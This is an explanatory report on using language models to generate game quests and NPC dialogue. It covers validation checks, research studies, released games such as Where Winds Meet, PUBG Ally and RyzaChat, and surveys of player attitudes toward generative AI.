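Suppose the game asks a model for a quest about Hanna's stolen ring without telling it what the village contains. It might write this speech:

"My mother's ring is gone. Old Bram saw the thief slip into the crypt under the chapel. Take him a bottle of plum brandy and he'll lend you the key."

This version is more inviting than the original errand because it has a witness, a bribe and a crypt. But the game has no Bram, chapel or brandy. The player could search every building in the village and still not know the quest is broken, because an impossible quest looks much like a hard one from inside the game.

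A validation step catches the problem before Hanna speaks. The program prompts the model for the quest as both data and prose, then runs four checks on it. In the table, the program rejects the first draft and prompts the model again with a list of the characters, places and items that exist. The second draft uses only names from the list but puts the mill key inside the locked mill.

| Check | Draft 1: Bram has the crypt key | Draft 2: the key is inside the mill | Draft 3: Corin sells the key |
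|---|---|---|---|
| All required fields are present | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Every name exists in the game | Fail: Bram, chapel, crypt, brandy | Pass | Pass |
| The engine can detect the goal | Not run | Pass | Pass |
| Some sequence of actions reaches the goal | Not run | Fail: the player needs the key to get the key | Pass: seven steps |

The third check matters because models tend to write goals such as "restore Hanna's peace of mind", which don't correspond to anything in the game state. The fourth check is one that planners already did. A model can therefore supply ideas and a planner can filter out the ones the game can't use, but someone still has to describe the actions by hand.

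A game can sometimes add what is missing instead of rejecting the draft. Creating a bottle of brandy is easy, and a spare character model could be used for Bram. Adding a crypt is much harder if nobody has built one.

Published systems tend to cover only the first one or two checks. Borawski and colleagues compared the model's output with a template for its format, a check the Bram draft would pass. Värtinen and colleagues checked names. They had replaced every proper noun with a placeholder such as "character_0", so one filter could reject any text containing a placeholder that wasn't in the input, and another could reject any text that left out an important one.

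These filters can't detect when the model uses a name in the wrong role. In one of the worst-rated descriptions, a moneylender named Mogrul introduces himself and says the player might also know him as Drovas Relvi, the man who owes him money. The filters didn't catch the mistake because both names were in the input.

Similar faults can appear during play. *Player-Driven Emergence in LLM-Driven Game Narrative* (Peng, Quaye and colleagues, 2024) presents Dejaboom!, a text mystery in which OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the characters' lines and described the results of actions. One player opened a wardrobe and asked about the miscellaneous items inside, and the game listed a flashlight among them. When the player tried to take it, the game replied that they couldn't carry it. GPT-4 had made up the flashlight, and the engine had no record of it. The error caused only a moment's confusion, but it would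 have been much more serious if a character had asked the player to bring a flashlight.

When a game's rules are too complicated to write down for a planner, developers can have a program play the quest. *A Large Language Model-Based Framework for Automated Game Quest Testing* (2026) describes a program in which a language model acts as a developer, analysing the task and generating sub-goals and sequences of actions, and as a player, planning how to reach its goals. The test environments included a hero game, a kitchen game and Minecraft. *Automated Smoke Testing for Multi-ending Game Quests via Large Language Models* (2026) covers quests with several endings. A smoke test is a quick check for basic faults, and here it would have to check each ending, since a player might be able to reach one but not another. Completing a quest shows that it has a solution, but a failed attempt is weaker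 evidence that it has none, because the tester may have played badly.

### Studies that tested text

In several of the best-known studies, players could not attempt the generated quests. Värtinen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, on most of their 978 quests, then used it to write ten descriptions for each of 50 quests they had set aside. They kept the answers of 345 players, who each rated 25 descriptions by how much they agreed that they would be happy to see the text in a video game. This gave an average of about 17 ratings per description.

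The descriptions had a median rating just above 2 on a scale from 1 to 4, below the midpoint of 2.5, and 22% of them were acceptable. Quality varied a lot, even among descriptions of the same quest. Players disliked illogical or contradictory text, repetition and dull lists of facts, but they disagreed about length and about how much a quest-giver should explain.

The study included no descriptions by human writers, so it can't show how far behind them the model was. Some players also judged the text more leniently because they knew a program had written it. The quests came mainly from games such as Baldur's Gate and Skyrim, so the model only had to describe what people had already designed.

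GPT-2's errors about which character was which are a poor guide to current models. Even in 2022, Värtinen and colleagues found that GPT-3 wrote noticeably more coherent versions of their worst quest, though they didn't ask players to rate these versions.

Borawski and colleagues used a much newer model to generate the whole structure. They ran their five stages 20 times to produce 20 worlds, 200 NPCs and 200 quests, each in a short and an expanded version. Four people scored a sample from 1 to 5.

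| Generated content | Structural completeness | Internal consistency | Narrative coherence | Ready for a designer to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 5.00 | 4.20 | 4.40 | 4.80 |
| Quests | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.40 | 3.40 |
| Expanded quests | 3.60 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.60 |

Consistency and coherence hold up well, an improvement on GPT-2. Borawski and colleagues conclude that quality didn't fall substantially as the content became more complex. But structural completeness, which game engines depend on, fell from 5.00 to 3.60. It measures whether the output contains every required field in usable form. The expanded-quest stage was also where the program most often failed to read the model's output. When that happened, it saved the raw text for a designer to repair by hand, which works during development but not in the middle of a game.

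All four evaluators had helped build the system, and nobody measured how well they agreed. Every run used the same five stages and none used a single prompt for comparison, so it is unclear how much the stages helped. There was also no game in which to test whether a player could finish any of the 200 quests.

*PANGeA* (Buongiorno, Klinkert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a system could stop players from taking a story off course. A model writes rules for the game from the designer's outline, such as a ban on mobile phones in a story set in 1920. When the player types something, the model first answers yes or no to whether it breaks a rule. If it does, the model identifies the rule and writes an in-character reply that leads the player back to the story.

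GPT-4 wrote attempts to cheat or go off topic in ten invented scenarios. Without the rules, Llama-3 8B, a small model, handled 28% of these attempts correctly and GPT-4 handled 71%. With the full system, Llama-3 8B handled 98% and GPT-4 handled 99%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the low starting figures are out of date, but the small model's improvement suggests that a well-designed check can make up for a weaker model.

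The test contained only messages that the system should correct, so a program that corrected every message would have scored close to 100%. A real game also has to leave legitimate messages alone. GPT-4 graded the results. Its verdicts had earlier matched those of 30 game design experts in 79 of 80 examples, but nearly all of those examples fell into one category, so the comparison showed little about how well GPT-4 recognised failures. *PANGeA* came with a playable detective prototype, Dark Shadows, but the percentages come from the simulated messages and don't measure whether players could complete its cases.

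*High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models* uses a small model for a much narrower task than generating a quest. In a hypothetical role-playing game, the player collects compromising facts about a rival and takes them to a scribe to have a smear poster made. The model writes the poster and ordinary code changes the characters' reputations, so a bad poster might be unfunny but can't leave the player stuck.

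GPT-4o passed 94% of the posters from a version of the model compressed to 1.3 GB. When one of the researchers graded posters by hand, 80% met a moderate standard and 45% met a strict one. Even at the strict standard, an acceptable poster took an estimated 3.6 seconds to produce, including repeated attempts but not the time spent judging them. The evaluation did not involve anyone playing the game.

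### Studies that people played

The game Dejaboom! has a quest with a fixed solution, but players can talk freely with its characters. The player relives the day of an explosion and has to find and defuse a bomb, which goes off every 30 steps. An ordinary text-adventure engine controls the places and objects. GPT-4 classifies each of the player's messages as an action, which goes to the engine, or speech, which goes to a character. Each character has a list of goals and conditions. For example, the Mad Hatter wants to hear a joke before he offers the riddle that reveals the bomb's location.

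Peng and colleagues gave 28 players an hour each to defuse a bomb in a game. Six succeeded, and 25 said they had enjoyed the game. The low success rate may be due to slow replies rather than a flaw in the quest. Players averaged 75 steps, and many complained of waiting 15 seconds for each reply. At that rate, they would have spent nearly 19 minutes of the hour waiting.

The study mainly examined what players tried that the designers hadn't planned. GPT-4 summarised each player's log as a set of strategies and compared them with the designers' own. It found 53 unplanned strategies, 43 of them unique. Players lied to Moriarty to win his confidence, asked Mrs Thompson to use her dog to find the Hatter, and tried to persuade Moriarty to defuse his own bomb.

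Many of these ideas failed. One player asked Merlin for a lesson in fire magic as a distraction and then tried to steal Merlin's bomb disposal kit, but Merlin replied that he couldn't hand it over without evidence. Free conversation let the player come up with this plan, but the quest had no way to carry it out. Peng and colleagues suggest that designers study such attempts and build the best of them into the game. Developers could then use the language model to collect ideas during development and test the new solutions like any others.

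They also report that the players who invented the most strategies tended to be those who enjoy discovery and experimentation. The evidence for this is thin, because only two of the six players who described themselves this way produced any unplanned strategies (11 between them).

In *Killer on Board*, Oudrup, Krog and colleagues (2026) had people play a murder mystery inspired by Agatha Christie's *Death on the Nile*, with characters run by a language model. They wanted to let players question suspects freely while keeping the story coherent. They call the results of their final experiment mediocre and conclude that the game did not fully achieve this goal. They also warn of hallucinations and stress the importance of choosing a model of the right size for role-playing.

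*QuestVille*, by Al-Nassar, Schaap and colleagues, describes an older system that put quests from two early models, GPT-2 and BERT, into a small game made for the purpose. The system belongs to the same generation as the quest descriptions of Värtinen and colleagues.

### Authored plot and player freedom

Oudrup and colleagues set out to solve a problem called the narrative paradox. An author wants events to happen in an order that makes a good story, but a player who is free to do anything may skip, spoil or reverse them. The problem is worst in a mystery, where the game is over if the murderer confesses in the first conversation, and the player can't make progress if no suspect will reveal anything. Dejaboom! had both faults: 14% of players thought the characters gave away information too easily, while 10% complained of repetitive replies, in some cases from characters who were extremely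 guarded.

*Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026) describes a game in which the model doesn't decide the plot. The game stores the story as a tree of facts, each with the prerequisites for revealing it. One model searches the tree for statements that the suspect may make at this point, another writes the dialogue from those statements alone, and a third checks that the dialogue conveyed the information. If Hanna's quest had used such a tree, Corin couldn't have mentioned the key until the player had found out about the mill, however cleverly they asked. The check on the dialogue is just as useful, because without it the game might record that the player has received a clue that Corin's reply left out. The drawback is that every reply takes three requests to a model.

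*Narrative Adherence in LLM driven Games* describes ChatRPG v3, a text game in which a model reads a prewritten adventure and guides the player through it. When a player tries something unreasonable or outside the story, the model redirects them with techniques based on those of human game masters, who gently steer players back without making them feel that they have lost control.

Redirection only works if the program can tell a disruptive idea from a good one, which is as much a matter of taste as of logic. A mobile phone doesn't belong in a story set in 1920. Stealing Merlin's kit wasn't in the plot of Dejaboom!, but it fits the setting and would be a good solution. A strict filter would reject both, while a lenient one might let players get the reward just by talking. Designers can't use *PANGeA*'s figures to choose between the two filters because the figures don't cover any messages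 that the system should have accepted.

A workable compromise is to fix the goal condition and a few essential facts but leave the route open. Hanna's quest ends when she has the ring, whether the player bought the key, picked the lock or persuaded Corin to fetch it. Each route needs actions that the engine supports, so the player's freedom still depends on which actions the developers have built.

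### Many quests that feel alike

Even if every generated quest can be finished, players may not want thousands of them. Kate Compton, who designs generative software, made the classic version of this objection in a 2016 essay. A program can generate 10,000 bowls of oatmeal, each with its oats in different positions, but people will still just see a lot of oatmeal. The 3,600 quests from the template have the same problem. Swapping Hanna's ring for a farmer's clock changes the data, but the player still walks somewhere, picks something up and walks back.

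Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University who studies AI and games, has a similar worry about generative AI. "The more content you generate, the more boring it might be," he said in NYU Tandon's *How generative AI could reinvent what it means to play*. He thinks developers should use the models' odd, "psychedelic" quality in new kinds of games.

Language models vary the wording and the story far more than a template does, but they still tend to repeat story patterns. Peng and colleagues cite earlier research in which, without human intervention, generated stories fell into a limited set of patterns. Borawski and colleagues scored the diversity of their quests at 4.2 out of 5 and of the expanded versions at 4.0, but they compared quests only within the same campaign. If all 20 campaigns had featured a corrupt council and an ancient artefact, the scores wouldn't have shown the repetition,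 though a player would have noticed it on starting a second campaign.

One reply to the objection is that players care less about the number of quests than about whether a quest responds to what they did. In the smear-poster game, a player who keeps cancelling building projects could find posters around town accusing them of never paying their contractors. The poster means something to the player because it refers to their own behaviour, and no list of prewritten insults could cover every habit. A quest could also refer to what the player did. If they took Corin's key without paying, his next request might be for somebody to catch the thief.

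Dejaboom! offers some support. Its players had to start the day again after each explosion, and some said they liked that it didn't unfold the same way every time. More than half named fluid conversation with the characters as the most enjoyable part. But every player had the same version of the game, and the technology was new to many of them, so the study can't separate the value of a responsive story from the appeal of novelty. The smear posters have not been tested with players. The reply is plausible. A fair test would compare many unrelated quests with a few that build on the player's earlier choices.

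### Whole quests in released games

At least one released game, Datumbox's *AI Noir*, generates whole cases. It is a text whodunit for computers and Android devices, and Datumbox advertises a new mystery in every session, with its own suspects, motives, locations and false leads. The player collects evidence, sorts it by suspect and accuses somebody. Each case meets the definition of a quest because the player has a goal, finding the killer, and needs evidence of means, motive and opportunity to reach it.

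The evidence for larger commercial games is much weaker. None of the studies above tested a commercial game with quests generated by a language model. *High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models* describes the use of large language models in commercial games as still very limited.

A text game also avoids much of the difficulty. If the story mentions a crypt, the crypt exists once the program describes it, and the player can walk in. The program still has to keep the clues consistent with one killer. In a 3D game, somebody also has to build the crypt, give it a door and make sure the player can get the key before going in.

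## Which games have tried it

Talking characters have made it into released games more than generated quests have. Players can cheer up a gloomy guard in a martial arts game or give spoken orders to a teammate in a firefight. Some of these characters are in finished games. Others are in early access games, which people can buy during development, or in short public tests or prototypes.

| Game or tool | Developer | Job of the generated character | How far it has got |
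|---|---|---|---|
| Where Winds Meet | Everstone Studio (NetEase) | Optional chat | Released; worldwide since November 2025 |
| Vaudeville | Bumblebee Studios | Murder suspect | Early access from 2023 |
| Suck Up! | Proxima | Householder who may let a vampire in | Released in 2023 |
| Retail Mage | Jam & Tea | Shop customer | Players were trying it by September 2024 |
| Whispers from the Star | Anuttacon | Castaway who needs advice | Released in August 2025 |
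| PUBG Ally | Krafton | Teammate | Public beta, June 17 to July 1, 2026 |
| MindSand in Starship Troopers: Extermination | Qualcomm | Squad of teammates | Conference case study, November 2026 |
| Neo NPC and Teammates | Ubisoft | Conversation partner; teammate | Prototypes from 2024 and 2025 |
| inZOI | Krafton | Resident of a simulated town | Early access; full release planned for 2027 |
| Mantella | A hobbyist | Any character in Skyrim | Free add-on since 2023 |
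| Darth Vader in Fortnite | Epic Games | Famous ally | Temporary feature, May 2025 |
| RyzaChat | Koei Tecmo and Spiral AI | Companion and quest partner | Released in Japan, August 2026 |

### Optional talk in a large game

Where Winds Meet is a free role-playing game about martial artists in tenth-century China. Soon after its worldwide release, around 190,000 people were playing at once on Steam, according to PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*. The programme of GDC (2026), a game developers' conference, reports over 15 million players in the first month. Youxichaguan's *With 80 million players and the No. 1 spot* cites a NetEase financial report that puts the total above 80 million. Many of these players may never have talked to the game's chatbot characters.

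*Where Winds Meet* has thousands of NPCs, of whom a few hundred are chatbots, according to GamingBolt's *What's the Deal With Where Winds Meet's NPC Chatbots?* (2025). Players can type to them or speak into a microphone. One of them, a guard named Zhao Dali, trains hard but doubts that training has any point. He grows fonder of players who build up his self-esteem. According to the game-guide site All Things How, the game covertly checks whether the conversation has met a particular condition. Meeting it can raise the character's friendship rank, and characters who become friends send weekly gifts by in-game mail, which are minor items that boost a statistic such as intelligence or musicality.

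A conversation can also start a fight. Fu Lubao, a character the player meets on a treasure hunt, threatens violence if the player doesn't hand over the treasure, and attacks if the player refuses and calls him a "little guy". Some players have talked characters into completing quests for them. The model's output therefore changes the game state, though mostly in small ways.

The chatbots don't replace the major characters, tell the main story or affect the lore. A player who never speaks to Zhao Dali misses some gifts but nothing essential. If Zhao Dali says something absurd, no later scene depends on it.

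An expansion to the game that opens on December 25, 2026 will add the city of Hangzhou with more than 15,000 NPCs (Kicevski, 2026, *Where Winds Meet's Jiangnan Region Will Bring Over 15,000 NPCs to Hangzhou*). These NPCs are not necessarily chatbots, and some may have no dialogue.

NetEase has also put large models into another online game, Sword of Justice. The programme of GDC (2026) credits the designer Chang Liu with leading the game's AI systems, which include an "Intelligent NPC network" and a bounty board in the open world. She aims to turn AI features into content that keeps players engaged well beyond launch. Makers of online games have a reason to experiment because they have to supply new content for years and can correct or remove a feature that goes wrong.

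### Conversation as the game itself

Players of Where Winds Meet who tire of a chatbot can go back to sword fighting, but several smaller games offer little besides conversation, so dull or senseless replies can ruin them.

In *Vaudeville*, the player is a detective who questions suspects about a series of murders. The player can ask anything, and an AI model writes the answers, which a synthetic voice reads aloud. The studio supplied the suspects and the crime, so the model's answers have to fit an existing mystery. Datumbox's *AI Noir* also generates the case, which is riskier.

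Suck Up! is a comedy about a vampire who can't enter a house without an invitation. The player puts on a disguise, knocks on a door and tries to talk the householder into opening it. A language model writes the householder's dialogue and decides whether the vampire gets in, while ordinary code handles the town, the costumes and the rule about invitations. The engine needs very little from the model beyond that decision. The comedy also helps, because it is funny when a householder believes a terrible lie, while the same mistake by a suspect would spoil a murder mystery.

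Retail Mage gives the model more to control. The studio, Jam & Tea, created the fantasy setting and leaves much of what happens in the shop to the model. Customers can look for objects and respond to one another, and the players work together to earn a five-star review. Parvini reported in 2024 that Jam & Tea was running Google's Gemma 2 on servers it rented from Amazon. Anyone can download Gemma 2, so the studio could keep using it even if Google retired it.

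Whispers from the Star has a single character, Stella, who is stranded on an alien planet called Gaia. Its studio, Anuttacon, belongs to Cai Haoyu, a co-founder of miHoYo, the company behind Genshin Impact. The player communicates with Stella by voice, text and video, and advises her on how to survive. The 2015 game Lifeline had much the same premise, but its players chose from prewritten replies. In Whispers from the Star, an AI model interprets what the player says and writes Stella's response, within a survival story that the studio planned.

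The premise of each game makes some of the model's weaknesses easier to forgive. A suspect has reasons to be evasive, and a customer in a magic shop may be eccentric. Stella can take a few seconds to reply because she is on another planet. The same pause or odd remark would be harder to excuse in a serious drama like Façade, where a married couple sit in the same room as the player.

### Teammates who take spoken orders

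Players have long given orders to computer-controlled teammates by pressing a key or picking a command from a wheel. Wei, Yang and colleagues point out in *F.A.C.U.L*, a project from the publisher Tencent, that commands such as "attack" and "defend" don't specify a target. Players can't use a wheel to say, "Shoot the one behind the blue truck, but wait until I've moved." A language model can interpret that sentence if the game gives it the truck's location.

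The most fully documented teammate of this kind is PUBG Ally, which Krafton made for its shooter PUBG: Battlegrounds. In PUBG, players land on an island, collect weapons and fight until one person or team survives. Two of Ally's developers, Hyunseung Kim and Yujeong Son, explained the system to NVIDIA, whose software it uses. A model with two billion parameters decides what Ally says and does. It runs on the player's computer along with the speech software, on graphics cards with as little as 8 GB of memory. Krafton also tried models on remote servers, but the delay was often too long for a fight.

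The model interprets what the player wants, coordinates with them and chooses actions, while a behaviour tree carries out those actions and handles movement, aiming and immediate reactions in combat. If somebody starts shooting, Ally can take cover without waiting for the model to respond. Kim and Son spent much of their engineering effort deciding which situations the tree should handle and which the model should handle.

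The developers also reduced the amount of information the model needed. Ally works on one map, Sanhok, and in one mode, with a fixed list of items that she can use, can recognise but not use, or should treat as absent. They gave a larger model a full description of this setting, had it write sample responses, and trained the small model on those responses. During a match, the small model queries the game for facts when it needs them, such as how much ammunition Ally has or whether enemies are nearby. The developers trained it to query again instead of relying on earlier results.

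Ally also remembers players from one match to the next. One player asked her to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and from the next match on she found it without a reminder. Krafton refined her using feedback from more than a thousand players because it considered the quality of a teammate hard to judge with automated tests.

The public could try Ally for two weeks in a separate mode, which TechRadar describes as a contest between pairs of one person and one AI teammate. Players in PUBG's ordinary matches therefore didn't face Ally or have to rely on her. Krafton's chief AI officer, Kangwook Lee, called the mode "an early step" in a statement to GamesBeat. According to All Things How, Ally sometimes missed enemies in plain sight and refused to talk about anything outside the match. That refusal makes her a dull companion, but it also prevents many conversations that could embarrass Krafton.

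Players also dislike AI teammates that perform too well, according to Seong Jun-sik, who leads Krafton's research on AI for games (Kwak, 2026, *Krafton: Users Dislike AI Bots That Play Too Well*, in Korean). Krafton is developing versions that range from a bot that merely fills an empty place to one that plays as well as a person.

By late July, Krafton hadn't decided whether to make Ally a regular service. Moon's Korean article *Krafton: PUBG Ally Received a Positive Response* (2026) reports that chief executive Kim Chang-han told investors that players had responded well and that an upgraded version was in development. The company was still considering whether it could make money from Ally. The AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026) describes a November 10 talk in which Hyunseung Kim presented lessons from the beta.

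The following day, Murali Mantravadi of Qualcomm presented the company's system for Starship Troopers: Extermination, a cooperative shooter in which squads fight giant insects. The system, called the MindSand Behavior Engine, gives the model the AI teammates' personalities and what they can perceive. The model plans where the squad should stand and how it should deal with obstacles, and the game's own code carries out the plans. The AI and Games Conference presents the system as a case study in adding AI teammates to a commercial game without rewriting it. It is a demonstration of Qualcomm's technology, and players shouldn't expect to find it in the game they buy.

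In 2024, Ubisoft showed Neo NPC, in which players talked to characters in a setting that GamesMarket describes as static. Ubisoft (2025) followed it with Teammates, a short first-person shooter in which the player searches an enemy base for five missing members of a resistance group. Two robots, Pablo and Sofia, accompany the player and follow spoken orders. A third character, Jaspar, is an assistant that has access to the game's lore and can change its settings on request. A few hundred people had played Teammates in a closed test when it was announced, according to Engadget's *Ubisoft made a prototype game with voice-controlled AI teammates*.

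Ubisoft has since moved the technology closer to its main games. Its chief executive, Yves Guillemot, said in February 2026 that the company's teams already had access to Teammates and were deciding how it fitted their plans (Parreno, 2026, *Ubisoft Has Deployed Their “Teammates” Generative AI Project To Their Developers*). In May, Ubisoft told investors it was spending more on Teammates (VGC, *Ubisoft working on new Assassin’s Creed, Far Cry, Ghost Recon*). Neither statement named a game that would include it.

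### Simulated residents

inZOI is a life simulation in the style of The Sims. Players design people, build them houses and watch how they get on. When Krafton put the game into early access in March 2025, it included an experimental option called Smart Zoi, which gives residents a small language model that runs on the player's graphics card. The player writes a description of a resident's personality, and the model uses it to produce the resident's thoughts and influence their choices. A considerate resident might give food to somebody who is hungry. At the end of the day, the model reviews what has happened and adjusts the resident's plans.

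This resembles the reflection in Generative Agents, the simulated town from 2023, but it uses a much smaller model and runs inside a commercial game. The game's ordinary code still provides the animations, needs such as hunger, and the list of possible actions, so the model can pick a strange action but can't invent one that the game has no way to show.

Strange choices are also less of a problem in inZOI than in a detective game, because residents have no plot to spoil, and one who hands out sandwiches at midnight may simply seem eccentric. Players can also turn the option off and still play the rest of the game. The game was still in early access in November 2026, with a full release and a PlayStation 5 version planned for 2027 (Jeong, 2026, *Krafton to Release All Five Gamescom Titles Next Year*, in Korean).

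### Player-made additions

Players can add AI dialogue to some existing games without waiting for the studio. Mantella, a free modification for Bethesda's 2011 game The Elder Scrolls V: Skyrim, lets them hold spoken conversations with characters who originally had only scripted lines. Its creator, known as Art from the Machine, connected the game to speech recognition, a language model and a speech synthesiser. The characters' replies can draw on earlier conversations and some information about their surroundings. Researchers have used Mantella to study how players talk to such characters.

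Mantella gives players a second way to talk to Skyrim's characters, while the game's own quests and written dialogue stay in place. A shopkeeper may promise a discount in conversation and then charge the usual price, because Bethesda's original shop menu still sets the price. Mantella can trigger a few actions, such as having a character follow the player, but most of Skyrim's code wasn't designed to take instructions from a conversation.

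Mantella also shifts the risk from the developer to the player, who installs it, picks the model and pays for the model if it runs on a company's servers. Bethesda doesn't have to apologise if a character says something out of place, such as a priest talking about football. Only people willing to set Mantella up will use it, and they are probably more tolerant of mistakes than someone who has just bought a new game.

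Platforms that host users' creations fall between studios and hobbyists. Meta tells visitors that some of its virtual worlds now contain characters that run on language models and may look much like anyone else there. It also warns that people may speak to one by accident, and that voice interactions include background sound. In Skyrim, by contrast, players who talk to such characters have chosen to install the software.

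### Famous characters and companions

Epic Games brought a generative AI character to a mass audience in May 2025, when it added Darth Vader to Fortnite during a Star Wars season. Players who beat him could recruit him to their squad and talk to him by voice. A Google model wrote his replies, which were spoken in a synthetic copy of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died the year before, and his family permitted its use. The game's usual code controlled how Vader fought. Players got him to swear within hours, and Epic quickly released a fix. Vader was a seasonal feature, and the season ended in June.

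A famous character like Darth Vader brings an audience and a well-known personality that a model's training data probably covers in depth. But players also know how Vader should talk, and a bad line from him is much more newsworthy than one from Zhao Dali. Fortnite's Vader feature was temporary and the main game didn't need it, yet its failure made news about both Star Wars and Fortnite.

RyzaChat also relies on a well-known character, but gives her much more to do. Ryza is the heroine of several games in Koei Tecmo's Atelier series about alchemists. *Popular RPG Series Turns Female Protagonist Into AI Companion* (Haddick, 2026) reports that the developers promise a nearly unlimited number of personalised quests with Ryza and other characters on her home island. A second mode is just for chatting. People still supply much of the material besides the text. The series' original artists drew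 new pictures, and the developers trained Ryza's synthetic voice only on recordings of the original Japanese actor.

Koei Tecmo and its partner, the start-up Spiral AI, launched RyzaChat on phones in Japan on August 26, 2026. They plan a worldwide release but have not set a date. The app is free to start, and players buy tokens to keep chatting once the free ones run out. Subscribers also get extra costumes. Selling tokens solves part of the cost problem because players who talk more pay more, but it also gives the companies a financial interest in keeping people talking. Haddick worries about players who become obsessed with their companion.

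RyzaChat is the clearest case of a large publisher putting generated text at the centre of a game. It is a separate phone app, though, so players who dislike the idea can keep buying Atelier games without encountering the chatbot.

### Large games that kept people in charge

The developers of two of the biggest games of 2026 and 2027 also promise streets full of convincing people, but without using a language model for the characters' dialogue.

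Playground Games' Fable, due on February 23, 2027, has more than 1,000 voiced NPCs. The studio cast around 100 actors for this "Living Population" alone and used no generative AI for the voices, according to GamingBolt's *Fable Studio Did Not Use Generative AI to Voice its NPCs*. The NPCs get up, go to work, relax and go home to bed. Studio founder Ralph Fulton recalled telling the art team that each NPC would need a bed.

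A studio that promises human voices can hardly offer open-ended dialogue, because actors can't record replies that don't exist yet. A character who answers any question aloud needs a synthetic voice. ARC Raiders, a shooter by Embark Studios, mixes actors' recordings with text-to-speech, which makes it easier to add lines later. Playground gave up that convenience by promising human voices, but it can have a person check everything its villagers say.

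Grand Theft Auto VI, released in November 2026, took the same approach on a larger scale. According to GamesRadar+'s *Rockstar has a whole team of GTA 6 writers*, Rockstar has a team in Los Angeles that writes dialogue specifically for pedestrians. It also has advertising and comedy writers in Los Angeles, New York and London. James Horton, the open-world writing director, said there were "no shortcuts" to building such a world. He wanted conversations to work both as noise for a player running past and as dialogue for one who stops to listen.

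Creative Bloq's *Rockstar art-directed 600,000 animations* explains that the passers-by react according to their temperament and aggression, where they are, what they have seen and how the player has treated them. Districts also have their own mix of residents and professions. There are about 600,000 animations, compared with 55,000 in Grand Theft Auto V.

A program can do all this with written lines and rules. If a nervous man sees the player crash a car, the game can pick a frightened line for him instead of an angry one, without generating new text. NPR's *How non-player characters in 'Grand Theft Auto VI'* (2026) credits such short lines, known as barks, with helping to make the world immersive. But like any scripted character, the man can't discuss the crash unless a writer gave him something to say about it.

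### Where studios accept the risk

Large studios have mostly used language-model characters where a bad reply does little harm. The chatbots in Where Winds Meet are optional and not part of the main story. Krafton tested Ally for two weeks on one map, separate from ordinary matches, and players can switch off Smart Zoi. Studios seem much less willing to use a model in scenes that every player must complete, where one wrong statement could block progress or give away the ending.

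Small studios have accepted more risk because they have more to gain. Free conversation is the reason to try Vaudeville, and it lets a small team offer more dialogue than it could write. If the experiment fails, the studio may lose a game, but it won't damage a series that earns billions.

For their AI teammates, Krafton and Qualcomm both let the model decide what to attempt but leave the execution, including aiming, to tested code. In Where Winds Meet, conversations with characters also have limited effects, usually earning at most a higher friendship rank and some small gifts.

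Fable and Grand Theft Auto VI fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence that their makers tried language models and rejected them. Microsoft announced Fable in 2020, and Rockstar confirmed in February 2022 that it was working on the next Grand Theft Auto, months before ChatGPT appeared. By the time a model could hold a decent conversation, both studios had spent years on written characters. They could also afford to hire many more writers and actors than a small studio can. A big game whose planning began in 2025, when much better models were available, would be a fairer test, but at the usual pace of development it is still several years from release.

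## What players say they want

Most players surveyed about generated dialogue dislike the idea, but many who talk to a language-model character enjoy it. These findings come from different groups, who answered different questions.

### Surveys of the gaming public

Quantic Foundry (2025), a company that studies why people play games, asked about quests and dialogue separately from art and music. From October to December 2025, 1,799 people answered its optional questions after taking a test of their gaming motivations. Of these, 83% were negative about generative AI for dialogue and 77% were negative about it for quests. For generative AI in games overall, 85% were negative, and 63% chose the most negative answer.

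In 2024 the company had used a single item, "AI-generated quests/dialogue", and only 46% of respondents were negative about it. The company concludes that attitudes have worsened significantly. The gap of more than 30 points makes that likely, but the questions differed. The 2024 item was in a list of game features that also included blockchain-based games, while the later question was about uses of generative AI. Respondents may have pictured a livelier world when answering the first question and a replacement for writers when answering the second.

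The survey's categories also don't separate content generated during play from content generated during development. A player might love to question a murder suspect in their own words and still object to a studio using a chatbot to write its cutscenes. The "dialogue" category covers both, so the 83% doesn't measure players' opinion of open-ended dialogue alone.

Players who care most about stories, the natural audience for better characters, were slightly more hostile to generative AI in games than others were. The correlation of -0.12 accounts for between 1% and 2% of the differences in attitude. Players who care about levelling up and better equipment were slightly more positive (0.15). Women and non-binary players were about 25 to 30% more likely than men to choose the most negative answer. Only 3% of those aged 13 to 17 were positive, compared with 22% of those aged 45 and over.

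Some reports have overstated the survey's size. Sarnowski (2026), in *The Numbers Are In*, says it had 1.75 million respondents, but that is roughly the number of people who have ever taken the motivation test.

Three other surveys found much less hostility. Simon Carless published one as *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?* He runs GameDiscoverCo, which analyses how people find and buy games. The other two come from the consultancies Bain (*Gaming Report*, 2026) and BCG (2025). BCG's figure on dialogue appears in GamesBeat's *Boston Consulting Group Video Gaming Report 2026*.

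| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantic Foundry | 1,799 people who had taken its test, late 2025 | Generative AI for dialogue and for quests | 83% and 77% negative |
| Carless | About 3,800 committed Steam players, summer 2026 | Buying a game that discloses any use of AI | 43% fine with it, 26% neutral, 31% negative |
| Bain | 5,339 gamers worldwide, June 2026 | Comfort with the industry's use of AI, compared with a year ago | 42% more comfortable, 44% the same, fewer than one in seven less |
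| BCG | About 3,000 gamers, published December 2025 | Concern about AI art, storylines or NPC dialogue | Under 10% concerned, even among older gamers |

Much of the conflict comes from differences in the questions. People can dislike something in a game and still buy the game. According to Gamereactor, Carless asked about "buying Steam games that have any kind of 'we used AI' disclosure". About 23% were not keen on such games, but only 8% would never buy one. Carless recruited his respondents through giveaways and warns that they are more committed than the average Steam player.

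Teenagers were the most negative group in Quantic Foundry's survey but the fastest to warm to AI in Bain's, where 59% of those aged 13 to 17 felt more comfortable with it. Part of the reason may be that Bain measured a change in comfort, so a player who went from hating the idea to merely disliking it counts as more comfortable. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because teenagers who take Quantic Foundry's test about their gaming motivations and then volunteer for more questions are unlikely to be typical. GamingBolt quotes the head of the games company Genvid as claiming that consumers generally don't care and that the next generation grew up with this material. Neither survey shows whether he is right about young players.

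BCG's figure is the hardest to reconcile with the others. GamesBeat doesn't give the survey question, and the result would mean little if people had to pick their worries from a long list or think of them unprompted. Both consultancies also advise companies that want to use AI, and Bain tells studios worried about their reputation that "the window to move is open".

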